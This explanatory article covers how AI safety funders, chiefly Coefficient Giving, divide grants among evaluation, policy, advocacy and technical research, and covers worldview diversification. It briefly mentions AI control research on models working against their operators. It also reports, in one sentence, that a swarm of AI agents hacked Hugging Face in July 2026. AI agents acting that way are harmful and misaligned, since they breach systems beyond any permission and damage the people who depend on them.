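# How AI safety funders spread grants across conflicting strategies

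## Who funds AI safety and where their strategies conflict

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, whether because people misuse it or lose control of it. AI companies and government institutes do some of this work. Nonprofits that rely on donations do much of the rest, and most of the donated money comes from a few very rich people. These donors have to choose among strategies based on different views of where the danger lies and who can remove it. For example, one grantee may need the AI companies' trust to do its job, while another campaigns to stop those companies from building their next model.

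A strategy bet is a grant, or a group of grants, that succeeds only if a particular account of how to make AI safe is right. For instance, a grant for testing AI models is a bet that a clear warning will change what companies or governments do. A funder can put all its money into the bet that looks best or spread it across many, including bets that work against each other. Grantmakers disagree about which is wise.

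### The funders

Critics have long pointed out that AI safety has few donors. Fortune (2025) described the work of Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who studies the funding of hundreds of groups that favour strict AI regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a small circle in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and estimates that this circle has spent more than $1 billion. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, took the research as proof that public distrust of AI is manufactured. A list of donors doesn't prove that, but the funding is concentrated, and people inside the field publish the figures.

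The figures below come from the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running digest last updated on 1 November 2026 by Manifund, an online platform for small public grants. For funders with several causes, the figures are meant to cover only AI safety.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
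| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11M |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10M |
| Manifund | $6M | $8M |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2M | $4M |

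The columns add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving's share falls from about 72 percent to about 54 percent, even though its giving more than doubles.

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly spends the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Smith (2026) reported in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that the couple's money makes up most of the $7 billion it has given away so far. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that the couple always meant Coefficient Giving's research to serve other donors too. Those donors are becoming important, and supplied over $200 million across all its causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving.

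The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose wealth is largely its large stake in OpenAI. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises major philanthropists on where to send their own money and does not rely on a single fortune. Astralis pools contributions from more than a dozen donors and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Macroscopic is a Swiss nonprofit that also makes for-profit investments. Manifund names its four founders but no outside donor.

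The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. It uses the S-process, in which several evaluators rate each applicant. In 2026 Moskovitz joined as a second funder. Of the $63.13 million recommended in that year's main round, Manifund attributes $34.10 million to Tallinn and $29.03 million to Moskovitz. Both men also back Lightcone Commons, a new fund with a similar process. Tallinn and Moskovitz therefore supply much of the money in three rows of the table.

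Manifund calls many of these numbers best guesses, and some of the money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient Giving granted BlueDot $25.6 million over three years, and BlueDot now makes its own grants. The numbers also exclude grants that funders keep private. The 2026 column mixes firm totals with hoped-for amounts. Longview's $200 million comes from hiring materials it has since taken down, and Macroscopic's $100 million is a ceiling for all its focus areas, including animal welfare. In August 2026, the expected totals for the year were still $350 million for Longview and $30 million for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so it is not unusual for an estimate to halve or double within three months.

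The most important number in the table, Coefficient Giving's $1 billion, was originally a forecast for AI and biosecurity together. By September 2026, however, in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving expected to commit more than $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding alone. The comparable totals were $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it committed $352 million in just August 2026. The $1 billion figure now looks like a fair, possibly low, estimate for AI.

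### What the money pays for

Most of the grants go to lab engagement, policy, public advocacy and technical research. These categories overlap, but each depends on different conditions to succeed.

Lab engagement is work done with AI companies, such as testing their models, advising them or holding a stake in them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and published an assessment of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in October 2026. METR fears that decision-makers will not see the danger coming, or will see it and fail to coordinate, and that events could then move too fast for anyone to respond. It thinks that for AI to go well, the world needs early warnings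 backed by evidence, and independent institutions that can see enough of AI development to verify what the companies do about risk. METR takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of the leading ones, but it does use model access and large amounts of free computing credit that the companies provide.

Policy work tries to change what governments require of AI companies and what governments can check. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, argues that the offices responsible for testing frontier models in the United States, Britain and the European Union are small teams without the means to test for the right risks or compare results across companies, so a legal duty to test creates only an appearance of safety. Other policy funders look beyond the governments that host the main developers. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund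 recommended $400,000 for the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works on international AI governance. Astralis, which also funds the institute, made the case for this sort of work in *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth around $10 million. Astralis argues there that countries other than the United States and China have leverage through the chip supply chain and could serve as neutral parties who verify an agreement. On this view, AI goes well if enough governments acquire the will and the technical competence to shape it.

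PauseAI, a campaign group that relies heavily on volunteers, works through public advocacy. In its *Theory of Change*, it calls for a global halt to frontier AI development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It argues that a halt in one country would not last because companies and states are racing one another. It sees two ways to reach an international halt. A few countries could start a treaty that others join, as happened with blinding laser weapons. Alternatively, a firm that the whole industry depends on could stop. Nvidia designs nearly all the chips used for training, TSMC makes them, and ASML builds the machines that TSMC needs. PauseAI tries to raise enough public pressure, through protests and lobbying, that politicians or those firms act.

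Campaigns to pause AI receive small sums. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, announced in *PauseAI US* (2026) that it had recommended a $200,000 grant to PauseAI's American counterpart. PauseAI warned in its appeal to donors, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, that it would run out of money in October 2026.

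Technical research, the fourth kind, looks for methods that make AI systems safer. Redwood Research helped to develop AI control, the study of how to get useful work from a powerful model without disaster, even if the model is working against the people who run it. This strategy succeeds if such methods arrive in time and the companies adopt them. Coefficient Giving reported that its staff had recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving. That grant is its largest ever for AI safety and 800 times the size of the PauseAI US grant.

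Redwood also shows how these strategies can overlap, because it is a technical research group that has done lab engagement. Smith reported that OpenAI brought Redwood in to help analyse the breach when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

### When one strategy's success harms another

METR and PauseAI want to prevent the same catastrophe and agree on much of the diagnosis, but their strategies conflict. Two strategies conflict when the success of one makes the other less likely to succeed or less valuable.

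METR can examine unreleased models and internal practices only if companies let it in. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an early statement about its pilots with Anthropic and OpenAI, describes them as informal and says evaluators should have formal arrangements and commitments on access, which METR did not yet have. Without them, an evaluator depends on companies' goodwill. A company that came to see outside testers as part of a campaign to shut it down would have reason to refuse them access, and a donor who visibly funded both could give it that impression. If PauseAI succeeded, nobody would be training new frontier models, and METR would lose much of what it now studies.

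Safety work can also harm the campaign for a pause. PauseAI lists a lack of urgency as one reason there is no pause, and if a trusted outsider examines a company and reports that the risk is low for now, people will feel less urgency. Some supporters of a pause also object to technical safety research because they think it often advances AI capabilities while being labeled safety work, or leaves researchers dependent on AI companies for computing power and model access.

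METR's and PauseAI's strategies conflict only partly, though. PauseAI wants a halt until people know how to proceed safely. Someone would have to judge when that point had been reached and whether anyone was cheating during the halt, and METR has the skills for both jobs. An alarming METR report would also be better campaign material than anything PauseAI could write itself. How much the two strategies conflict therefore depends partly on what METR finds, which funders don't know when they make the grant.

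Many projects compete for the same money without conflicting in this sense. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists recommendations of $548,000 for METR, which evaluates frontier models, and $1.5 million for SecureDNA, which screens orders for synthetic DNA to catch dangerous sequences. The two compete for funds, but better DNA screening does METR no harm. The same round included $1.607 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. That grant competes with METR's and would also undercut METR's work if the institute got its way. A donor with unlimited money could end the competition between METR and SecureDNA, but not the tension between evaluating frontier models and stopping them.

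### Marginal value, risk and correlation

Arguments about how to divide money among such strategies draw on economic ideas such as marginal value, which is the good that the next dollar given to a project would do. This can differ greatly from the average good done by the dollars the project already has. An excellent organisation with a full budget may have little use for another million. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving said it could typically offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the marginal AI safety grants of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. This was partly, it explained, because Good Ventures is not well placed to support some organisations and areas, which leaves good uses of money there for other donors.

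Marginal value usually falls as money comes in, because a sensible organisation does its most useful work first. Economists call this diminishing returns. Suppose a donor has $3 million to divide between a testing project and a campaign, and each successive million does the following amount of good, in arbitrary units:

| | First million | Second million | Third million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
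| Testing | 10 | 6 | 3 |
| Campaign | 7 | 5 | 4 |

Putting all three million into testing yields 19 units, and putting it all into the campaign yields 16. Putting two million into testing and one into the campaign yields 10 + 6 + 7 = 23. The donor does best by giving each million to whichever option has the higher marginal value at that point, which leads to a mixed portfolio even if the donor doesn't value variety for its own sake.

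If the two projects interfere, so that funding both destroys 5 units of good, the best split yields 18 units instead of 23. The donor should then put all $3 million into testing, which yields 19. If the interference destroys only 3 units, the split yields 20 and is still the better choice. Without interference, diminishing returns make the split 4 units better than funding testing alone, so funding both makes sense as long as the interference destroys less than that. Real funders don't have these numbers, and much of their disagreement is about what the numbers should be.

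A risk-neutral donor tries to maximize the expected amount of good, however widely the outcomes vary. Such a donor would choose a one-in-ten chance of 100 units of good over a certain 9, because the gamble's expected value is 10. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organization took an early interest in AI for a similar reason, because the outcome was big enough to justify the attention even though its probability seemed low. Ordinary investors spread their savings largely to avoid a ruinous loss. A donor who is risk neutral about doing good needs a different reason to spread grants, such as diminishing returns.

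Bets are correlated when they tend to succeed or fail together because they share a cause. Suppose a donor makes two grants, each with an even chance of success, and a single success is enough to avert a disaster, while a second adds nothing. The chance of averting the disaster is 75 percent if the grants are independent, 50 percent if they always succeed or fail together, and 100 percent if one succeeds exactly when the other fails. Even a risk-neutral donor should pay for the higher chance of averting the disaster, although the expected number of successes is one in every case.

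Reasons why AI safety grants might fail together are easy to find. METR and Redwood would both lose opportunities if AI companies stopped admitting outsiders, even though funding METR is a bet on evaluation and funding Redwood is a bet on technical research. Grants can also fail together because they all relied on the same mistaken judgment, or because the funding runs out. Austin Chen, the founder of Manifund, raised that last possibility in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), where he wrote that he suspected Tallinn and Moskovitz both had much of their wealth tied to AI.

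## The case for dividing a large fortune among worldviews

Through Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz and Tuna's fortune pays for much besides AI safety, including malaria nets and campaigns to get hens out of cages. Coefficient Giving practises worldview diversification, which means putting substantial money behind each of several worldviews it finds plausible. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and used to run it, defined a worldview in *Worldview Diversification* (2016) as a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving.

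Worldviews can differ on morality, facts or method, and people who hold different ones would spend the same billion dollars differently. One person might think that a chicken's suffering matters nearly as much as a human's. Another might think that almost all the good a donor can do lies in the distant future. A third might think that the other two rely on guesses nobody can check.

### Why a donor might back only one worldview

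Karnofsky began with the case against his own policy, using chickens as an example. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100. Coefficient Giving estimated that cage-free campaigns spared more than 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen's life is then 25 percent better for two years, a dollar buys the equivalent of 100 years of hen life.

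Someone who values a year of a hen's life as much as a year of a human's should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If humans matter 10 to 100 times as much as hens, the campaigns are still 100 to 1,000 times better. If hens don't suffer in a way that matters, the campaigns do no good. The two causes are roughly equal only if a human year is worth about 10,000 hen-years, and it would be quite a coincidence if that were the true ratio.

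A donor with perfect information would probably find one worldview far better than the others. Even under uncertainty, it might be best to fund only one. If a worldview, when right, would lead to opportunities 10,000 times better than the rest, even a 1 percent chance that it is right makes it about 100 times better in expectation.

Karnofsky wanted Coefficient Giving to be risk neutral, and accepted that it might back a misguided worldview and accomplish very little. A philanthropist whose grants all fail faces no extra penalty comparable to an investor's bankruptcy. Coefficient Giving's current statement of the policy, *Worldview Diversification* (late 2025), makes the same point.

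### How diminishing returns favour spreading

Karnofsky's first reason for dividing the money among worldviews was diminishing returns. He thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could pay for the best opportunities in a field like farm animal welfare or AI risk, help the field grow and attract other donors. Beyond that point, he guessed, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. He saw little sign of diminishing returns in some other causes, such as giving cash to the global poor.

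Suppose a donor has ten equal portions of money to divide among ten worldviews. The first portion given to the best worldview does 5 units of good, and the first portion given to any of the other nine does 1 unit. Giving one portion to each worldview does 5 + 9 = 14 units of good. Giving all ten to the best one only doubles the good done by its first portion, from 5 units to 10. Spreading the money does 40 percent more good, even though one worldview is clearly better than the rest and the donor doesn't care about risk.

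The answer changes if the best worldview is better by a wider margin:

| Value of the best worldview relative to each other one | All money in the best | Equal split among ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 times | 10 | 14 |
| 9 times | 18 | 18 |
| 100 times | 200 | 109 |
| 1,000 times | 2,000 | 1,009 |

With these returns, concentrating and splitting equally do the same amount of good when the gap is ninefold. Above that, concentrating does more, and when the gap is very large, an equal split loses almost half the good that concentrating would do.

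A donor could also choose a split between these extremes. If every tenfold increase in money doubled the good at every scale, the ideal share for a worldview five times as good as the others would be about 53 percent, and the total would be 15.7 units. For a worldview 100 times as good, the ideal share would be about 99 percent. Diminishing returns can therefore justify large budgets for several worldviews only if the donor thinks those worldviews are fairly close in expected value.

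Karnofsky accepted that condition and thought the leading worldviews met it. He noticed that intelligent, reasonable people rejected each one despite knowing the arguments for it, and he could imagine any of the worldviews looking best after more thought. He contrasted his view with that of people who would focus on the far future even if the arguments for doing so had a 99 percent chance of being misguided, because the stakes would be so high if the arguments were right. He admitted that his own uncertainty was difficult to model formally.

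The expected-value argument depends mostly on this judgment. A donor can make it and still accept the chicken example, where causes differed by a factor of thousands. If one of ten worldviews is 10,000 times better than the others and the donor has no idea which, all ten have the same expected value. But a donor who has even a moderately good idea which one it is should give it nearly everything.

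Karnofsky also considered what happens if the estimates contain mistakes. Suppose that, unknown to the donor, one of the ten worldviews is really worth 1,000 units per portion and another is worth nothing. A donor who spreads the money gets at least 1,008 units. A donor who puts it all in the apparent favourite has a one-in-ten chance of having chosen the 1,000-unit worldview, and can expect about 208 units. This argument for hedging also depends on diminishing returns. If ten times the money did ten times the good, the concentrated donor could expect about 1,040 units, slightly more than the donor who spreads the money.

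The argument is meant for the very rich. Someone who gives $10,000 a year will not exhaust the good opportunities in any of these fields, so their last dollar does nearly as much good as their first. Karnofsky didn't think worldview diversification made sense even for someone giving $100,000 a year, or for anyone highly confident that one cause was far better than the others.

### When worldviews have no common unit

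The calculations above assume that the donor can measure the good done under every worldview in the same units. When the disagreement is about values, the choice of unit can determine the result.

Suppose a donor thinks it equally likely that a chicken matters 1 percent as much as a human and that it doesn't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is then worth 0.5 percent of a person on average, so helping 200 chickens is as good as helping one person. Because a dollar can help so many more chickens than people, cage-free campaigns do far more good per dollar by this measure.

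Now suppose the donor uses chicken lives as the unit. On the first view, a human is worth 100 chickens. On the second, a human is worth, say, a billion. The average is about 500 million chickens per human, so the malaria nets look far better. The donor's beliefs and the odds are the same in both calculations. When Coefficient Giving considered this problem in 2018, it found using human lives as the unit more intuitive, because more does seem to be at stake if animals count, but it knew of no clear principle for preferring that method.

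Disagreement about method causes a similar problem. Some people leave animals out of their giving because they distrust made-up numbers for how much a chicken matters, even though they think chickens might matter. A donor could assign a probability to these people being right and use it in an expected-value calculation, but that would settle the dispute with the kind of calculation they distrust.

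Karnofsky offered a way to share money without a common unit. People with different values who met before any of them knew who would be rich might agree that whoever ended up with vastly more money would also fund the others' causes, up to the point where returns fall sharply. Philosophers call this sort of device a veil of ignorance. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes*, a plain-language account of the 2018 plans, compares the agreement to one between friends who buy lottery tickets and promise to split the winnings.

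Karnofsky's estimate of diminishing returns shows why people with different causes would agree in advance to share a fortune. Suppose ten people each favor a different cause and each has a one-in-ten chance of getting the whole fortune. If the winner keeps it all, the winner's cause gets 2 units of good and the others get nothing, so each person can expect 0.2 units for their own cause. If the winner shares it equally, every cause gets 1 unit for certain. The agreement therefore makes everyone five times better off in expectation, by their own standards, although the eventual winner's cause gains half as much as it would have without the agreement.

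This agreement is hypothetical, so a rich donor who is certain of one set of values could reasonably ask why it should bind anyone. Karnofsky's argument works better for donors who are torn, as he was, about which of these imaginary people they most agree with. Even then, someone has to decide which worldviews to include, and adding an eleventh would shrink the share of the other ten.

In 2018 Coefficient Giving added what it called the "outlier opportunities" principle. Under this principle, a donor should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good according to one worldview to do a huge, unusual amount according to another. This can mean turning down the option with the highest expected value. In its hypothetical example, a donor has $100 million and values a chicken's year at 0.5 percent of a human's. Cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, which the donor counts as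 5 human-years. GiveWell's top charities improve one human-year per $500, so the campaigns look 2,500 times better.

Then the donor discovers a treatment for a rare disease that would improve 2 million human-years for $1 million, or 2 human-years per dollar. The treatment is 1,000 times better than the other ways of helping people, but still less than half as good as the campaigns by the donor's own estimates. A strict maximizer would not fund it, but Coefficient Giving thought there was a strong intuitive case for doing so. The principle of funding such outliers captures something many people feel, but it gives little guidance on what counts as an outlier, and almost any cause's first million dollars could qualify.

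### Dividing the money into buckets

Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures applied these arguments in a 2018 plan to divide the capital into three buckets and treat each as if it belonged to a person with different values. For the "long-termist" bucket, they would judge grants by how much they improved the odds of a good long-run future for civilisation. For the two "near-termist" buckets, they would judge grants by their benefits over a shorter period, counting only humans in one and including animals in the other.

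Good Ventures expected the long-termist buckets together to receive at least 50 percent of the money. It reasoned that an enormous number of people could live in the future if humanity avoids catastrophe, and that recent advances in powerful technologies had made this an unusually good time to reduce the danger. About another 10 percent would go to direct aid, which Coefficient Giving also called "straightforward charity". This meant grants that clearly help people in need without relying on exotic assumptions, in practice mostly GiveWell's recommendations. Policy work and scientific research would each get at least $50 million a year. The plan set no fixed share for farm animal welfare, but Good Ventures expected to keep at least the existing commitment.

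The 10 percent for straightforward charity did not follow from any of the three worldviews. Karnofsky felt that a person giving away billions should not give little or nothing to known, outstanding ways of helping the poor. Others on the board agreed that the amount should be significant, but generally not for his reasons. They worried more about self-deception, because so many of the organisation's other projects were ambitious and hard to check.

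Coefficient Giving had several ideas for setting the remaining shares. It could give each worldview money in proportion to how plausible it seemed. It could also give extra weight to worldviews with more at stake. If a worldview has only a 20 percent chance of being right but would make the best grants 1,000 times better if it were, a 20 percent share may be too small. Or it could work out what deals supporters of the different worldviews would have made with one another. For instance, they might have agreed that long-termists would get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing turned out to be higher than expected, and less if it was lower.

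Ajeya Cotra, who worked on these allocations, discussed that third idea in an interview, *Ajeya Cotra on worldview diversification and how big the future could be* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). If the greatest threat to humanity turned out to be an asteroid with a one-in-10-million chance of striking, it would seem unfair for long-termists to keep a third of the money, because they would have agreed in advance to give it up in such a safe world. Cotra found the basic idea compelling but didn't want to move too much money because of it. To enforce such a deal, someone has to judge what the parties would have expected before they knew the facts. For example, the buckets' budgets could depend on whether there are more or fewer animals on factory farms today than a well-informed person would have predicted at the start of the Industrial Revolution, and it is hard to see how anyone would settle that.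 Cotra wanted to mix all three methods.

Some of Karnofsky's reasons for diversifying had more to do with running an organisation than with moral philosophy. Staff with experience in several causes can quickly expand work on the right one if the evidence changes. They can also advise donors who have different priorities. A foundation that makes only long-shot bets in one field might never have a success, even if all its decisions were sound, which would make it hard to learn from its record. Funding ten unrelated causes gives it a better chance of at least one success. Karnofsky cautioned that the same people made all the bets using the same style of reasoning, which limits this benefit.

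### The current version

Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews:

- **Global Health and Wellbeing** generally favours evidence, feedback and measurable gains, often for some of the world's poorest people.
- **Global Catastrophic Risk** aims to prevent unlikely events that could do extraordinary harm or permanently limit humanity's potential.
- **Scientific and Technological Progress** emphasises improvements in discovery and innovation that build on one another.
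- **Animal-Inclusive** extends moral concern to animals.

The list no longer divides worldviews into near-termist and long-termist. Science now counts as a worldview of its own, whereas in 2018 it had a budget mainly because scientific expertise would be useful whichever worldview turned out to be right.

The main argument has changed too. Karnofsky argued first from expected value, then wondered whether it made sense to compare worldviews that way. Coefficient Giving now says its most compelling argument is that worldviews often lack a shared scale. It therefore generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and accepts that this won't maximise its impact by any single standard. It admits that this position is controversial in philosophy. For readers who think a common scale is possible, it falls back on diminishing returns. The current statement doesn't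 mention the veil of ignorance or give percentages, and Coefficient Giving says it has no precise formula.

Without published shares, the best guide to the division is where the money goes. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). By Manifund's figure of $409 million, AI safety received roughly two-fifths of that. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for the year from $175 million to $1 billion, which *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes as a one-off surge. Coefficient Giving also expects to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, so global health should get about as much as AI safety that year.

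Neither cause had to lose funding for the other to gain it. Coefficient Giving reported in December 2025 that Good Ventures' available assets had risen by roughly 50 percent since the end of 2023. While a fortune grows that quickly, its owners can fund several worldviews generously at once. They would learn more about how they really weigh those worldviews if they had to make cuts.

### Objections to the buckets

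Separate budgets can waste money even when each one is well spent. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Sempere (2023) considered a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year. The budgets stay the same even in years when one cause offers better opportunities than another.

Suppose the two causes are global health and animal welfare. In the first year, another million dollars for health would do 10 units of good for people, while the last million spent on animals does only 2 units of good for animals. In the second year, these figures are reversed. The funder could move a million from animals to health in the first year and a million back in the second. People and animals would each gain 10 units and lose 2, leaving both 8 units better off.

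One can see that this is an improvement without deciding how many chickens a human is worth, so the objection is awkward for a funder that justifies its buckets by saying that no such comparison is possible. Leaving the budgets alone is also inconsistent with any fixed exchange rate between the two, because the funder acts as if 2 animal units were worth more than 10 human units in the first year and as if 2 human units were worth more than 10 animal units in the second.

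A partial solution is to let each bucket carry money forward. The 2018 plan allowed this when grants looked weak, so the animal bucket could have kept its last million for the second year. The health bucket would have needed a loan, however, because its good year came first. Coefficient Giving also wanted fairly stable budgets for each cause so that specialist staff could plan, and that stability creates the problem. But it multiplied its GiveWell commitment nearly sixfold in seven months, so it is clearly not running the rigid scheme that Sempere criticised.

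Sempere accepted that trades between buckets could repair the flaw but saw them as a hack, since the exchange rate would depend on how stubbornly each side negotiated. He preferred to estimate the relative value of different causes directly and move money until the last dollar given to each did equal good. He thought better estimates would cost less than $10 million, a small sum beside a fortune of tens of billions. But he described such estimates as very rudimentary for speculative long-termist work, which includes much of AI safety. In the example above, trading improves the outcome without any such estimates.

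Others accept the buckets but would divide the money among them differently. *Open Phil Should Allocate Most Neartermist Funding to Animal Welfare*, a 2023 critique, argued that animal welfare is so much more cost-effective than human causes that it should receive most of the near-termist budget. Emily Oehlsen, who then led Coefficient Giving's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, replied that the funder's own estimate put the cost-effectiveness of the next animal grant and the next human one within a factor of ten of each other, compared with the critique's factor of about 1,000. The early figure of 200 hens per dollar came from a quick calculation based on the first successful campaigns, and by 2023 Coefficient Giving had funded many of the best opportunities.

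Oehlsen also explained that human and animal grants each had their own minimum standard, and that Coefficient Giving was unsure whether it should try to equalise the value of the last dollar across the two. This answer is candid, but it leaves open the central question of whether the two kinds of good are comparable. A tenfold gap is a reason to move money if they are, but it is hard to say what the gap measures if they aren't.

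Chappell (2024), in *EA "Worldviews" Need Rethinking*, likes worldview diversification but doubts that the old list of worldviews could justify the actual grants. He objects mainly to the near-termist bucket that counted only humans. He sees no good reason for a donor who cares about near-term suffering to ignore animals, or for one who wants to follow common sense to ignore the future. He proposes three buckets instead. One would simply reduce suffering, often by helping animals. Another would build up humanity's capacities in reliable ways, such as improving health, and the last would fund long shots with enormous potential. Donors would choose among them based largely on how much they trust speculative estimates and how much they expect healthier people to go on to contribute.

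Chappell meant this to leave the grants mostly unchanged, but it might not. A funder that wants to build capacity would have some reason to favour people in richer countries, who can often contribute more, over the very poorest. Chappell answers that saving a life costs so much less in poor countries that the poorest probably still come first. That may be true, but the case for malaria nets would then depend on a forecast about productivity, whereas many people who give to global health think saving a child's life is worth doing for its own sake.

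The current list partly reflects Chappell's view, since it describes Global Health and Wellbeing mainly by its interest in evidence and measurable results, and no longer by which beings count or when they live. Chappell has since defended diversification on more general grounds. In *The train to crazy town* (2026), he argues that people are too prone to error to rely entirely on one chain of abstract reasoning, and that a portfolio limits the damage if some of the money goes to a worldview that doesn't deserve it. He concedes that the exact shares are somewhat arbitrary.

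### Why the method does not choose among AI strategies

Almost all of Coefficient Giving's AI safety work belongs to a single worldview, Global Catastrophic Risk. METR's donors and PauseAI's donors may disagree about nearly everything a funder could do about AI, but they want to prevent the same catastrophe. They disagree mostly about facts, such as whether AI companies would act on a warning and whether an international halt would hold. In principle, both could measure success by how much each grant lowers the chance of that catastrophe, so they don't need to weigh chickens' welfare against humans' or bargain over different values.

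Karnofsky's definition of a worldview covers debatable beliefs about facts and method, so these positions could count as worldviews too. But Coefficient Giving's lead argument, that people disagree about what is valuable, still wouldn't apply. The argument from diminishing returns would, but it is weaker when grants undercut one another, as grants to METR and PauseAI can. If the ten options in Karnofsky's example were AI strategies, and funding them all destroyed more than 4 of the 14 units, the donor would do better to put everything into the best one.

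Under Coefficient Giving's 2018 plan, senior staff would recommend how much each cause should get, and specialists in each cause would decide most of the grants within it. The specialists would judge a long-termist grant against other long-termist grants the same money could fund. So a specialist with a billion dollars for AI safety would still have to decide whether to fund the evaluators, the campaigners or both.

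## How Coefficient Giving chooses among strategies within AI safety

Berger wrote in March 2026 that Coefficient Giving had no single theory of how to make AI go well, and was spreading its funding across work that seemed good in many different futures. Its grants do pay for many kinds of work, but the large ones it has publicised mostly suit a future in which companies keep building more powerful AI, and better information, safety methods and trained people can make the outcome safe.

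### Who decides

Coefficient Giving has separate teams funding technical research, governance and policy, and capacity building, which means training people and building up organisations. In 2025 Claire Zabel started another team to work out what to do if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, arrives within a few years. Coefficient Giving says the older teams hedge between early and late arrival. Its grants are therefore spread across possible timelines as well as methods. Timing matters because a scholarship that produces a researcher in 2031 helps little if the decisive year is 2028, and a project rushed out for 2028 may be wasted if the decisive year comes later.

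Grants reach these teams in three ways, according to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruiting post by one of Coefficient Giving's grantmakers. Some start as proposals, which staff often reshape. Others renew the funding of past grantees, especially the best performers. Increasingly, staff look for a gap in the field, design a project to fill it, recruit a founder and help the founder get started. They want, for example, a credible scorecard for AI companies, more specialised auditors and technology for verifying agreements. Staff moved towards this work as they came to expect powerful AI sooner, because many of the gaps had attracted no good applications.

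Creating a grantee takes far more staff time per dollar than answering an application. The post's author expected each new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. One hire's opinions can therefore matter as much as those of a whole foundation such as Macroscopic, which gave $30 million in all of 2025.

For a typical grant, Coefficient Giving now requires active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If half of the possible reviewers would approve a grant, it has a one-in-two chance of passing when one of them must agree, but a one-in-eight chance when three must agree and they judge independently. Requiring fewer approvals should therefore let through more unusual bets and more mistakes. The effect on contested strategies may be small, however, because Coefficient Giving cut its procedures most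 for grants clearly above its standard, and Berger wanted shorter reviews for lower-risk grants.

In an interview, *The world's most intellectual foundation is hiring* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Karnofsky described a more direct way to protect bets that leadership doubted, a rule of thumb called 50/40/10. Roughly, he wanted to be convinced by the grants that made up half of a programme officer's spending, and to see how another 40 percent could turn out well. Officers could spend the last 10 percent without persuading him, provided the grants didn't look harmful. He also said that Coefficient Giving tried to find great people and give them autonomy, and that its choice of causes had depended partly on whom it could hire.

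A tenth of a $1 billion budget would be $100 million, 500 times the grant the Future of Life Institute recommended for PauseAI US. Coefficient Giving's 2026 descriptions of its approval process don't mention the rule, so it is unclear whether anyone still follows it.

Tuna and Moskovitz make the final decisions about their own money. Staff only recommend grants, as Berger explained in his report on 2023 (published under the organisation's old name, Open Philanthropy). He wrote that the couple were becoming more involved, and that some decisions staff would recently have made alone would now reflect the couple's views, though he expected them to keep deferring to staff a good deal. A strategy can therefore go unfunded because a specialist rates it poorly or because the donors don't want to pay for it, and an outsider sees the same result in both cases.

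### From funding disagreement to commissioning projects

When Coefficient Giving entered the field in 2015, it often couldn't tell whether an intervention would help or do harm. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Berger and Oehlsen, recounts how Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the funder's AI governance work, described the problem in 2020. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might give the lead to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI development might make international politics more cooperative, or it might leave too little time to prepare.

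Coefficient Giving responded by funding academic research, policy institutions and training, and by letting grantees pursue their own approaches. Many grantees disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, which Berger and Oehlsen regard as a strength of the method. Training is a particularly good hedge, since a capable researcher can switch strategies when the evidence changes. The programme now called MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars) got its first $250,000 in 2019, when it was a side project of students linked to Stanford. It now trains around 100 people at a time, and its alumni work at AI companies, in governments and at nonprofits.

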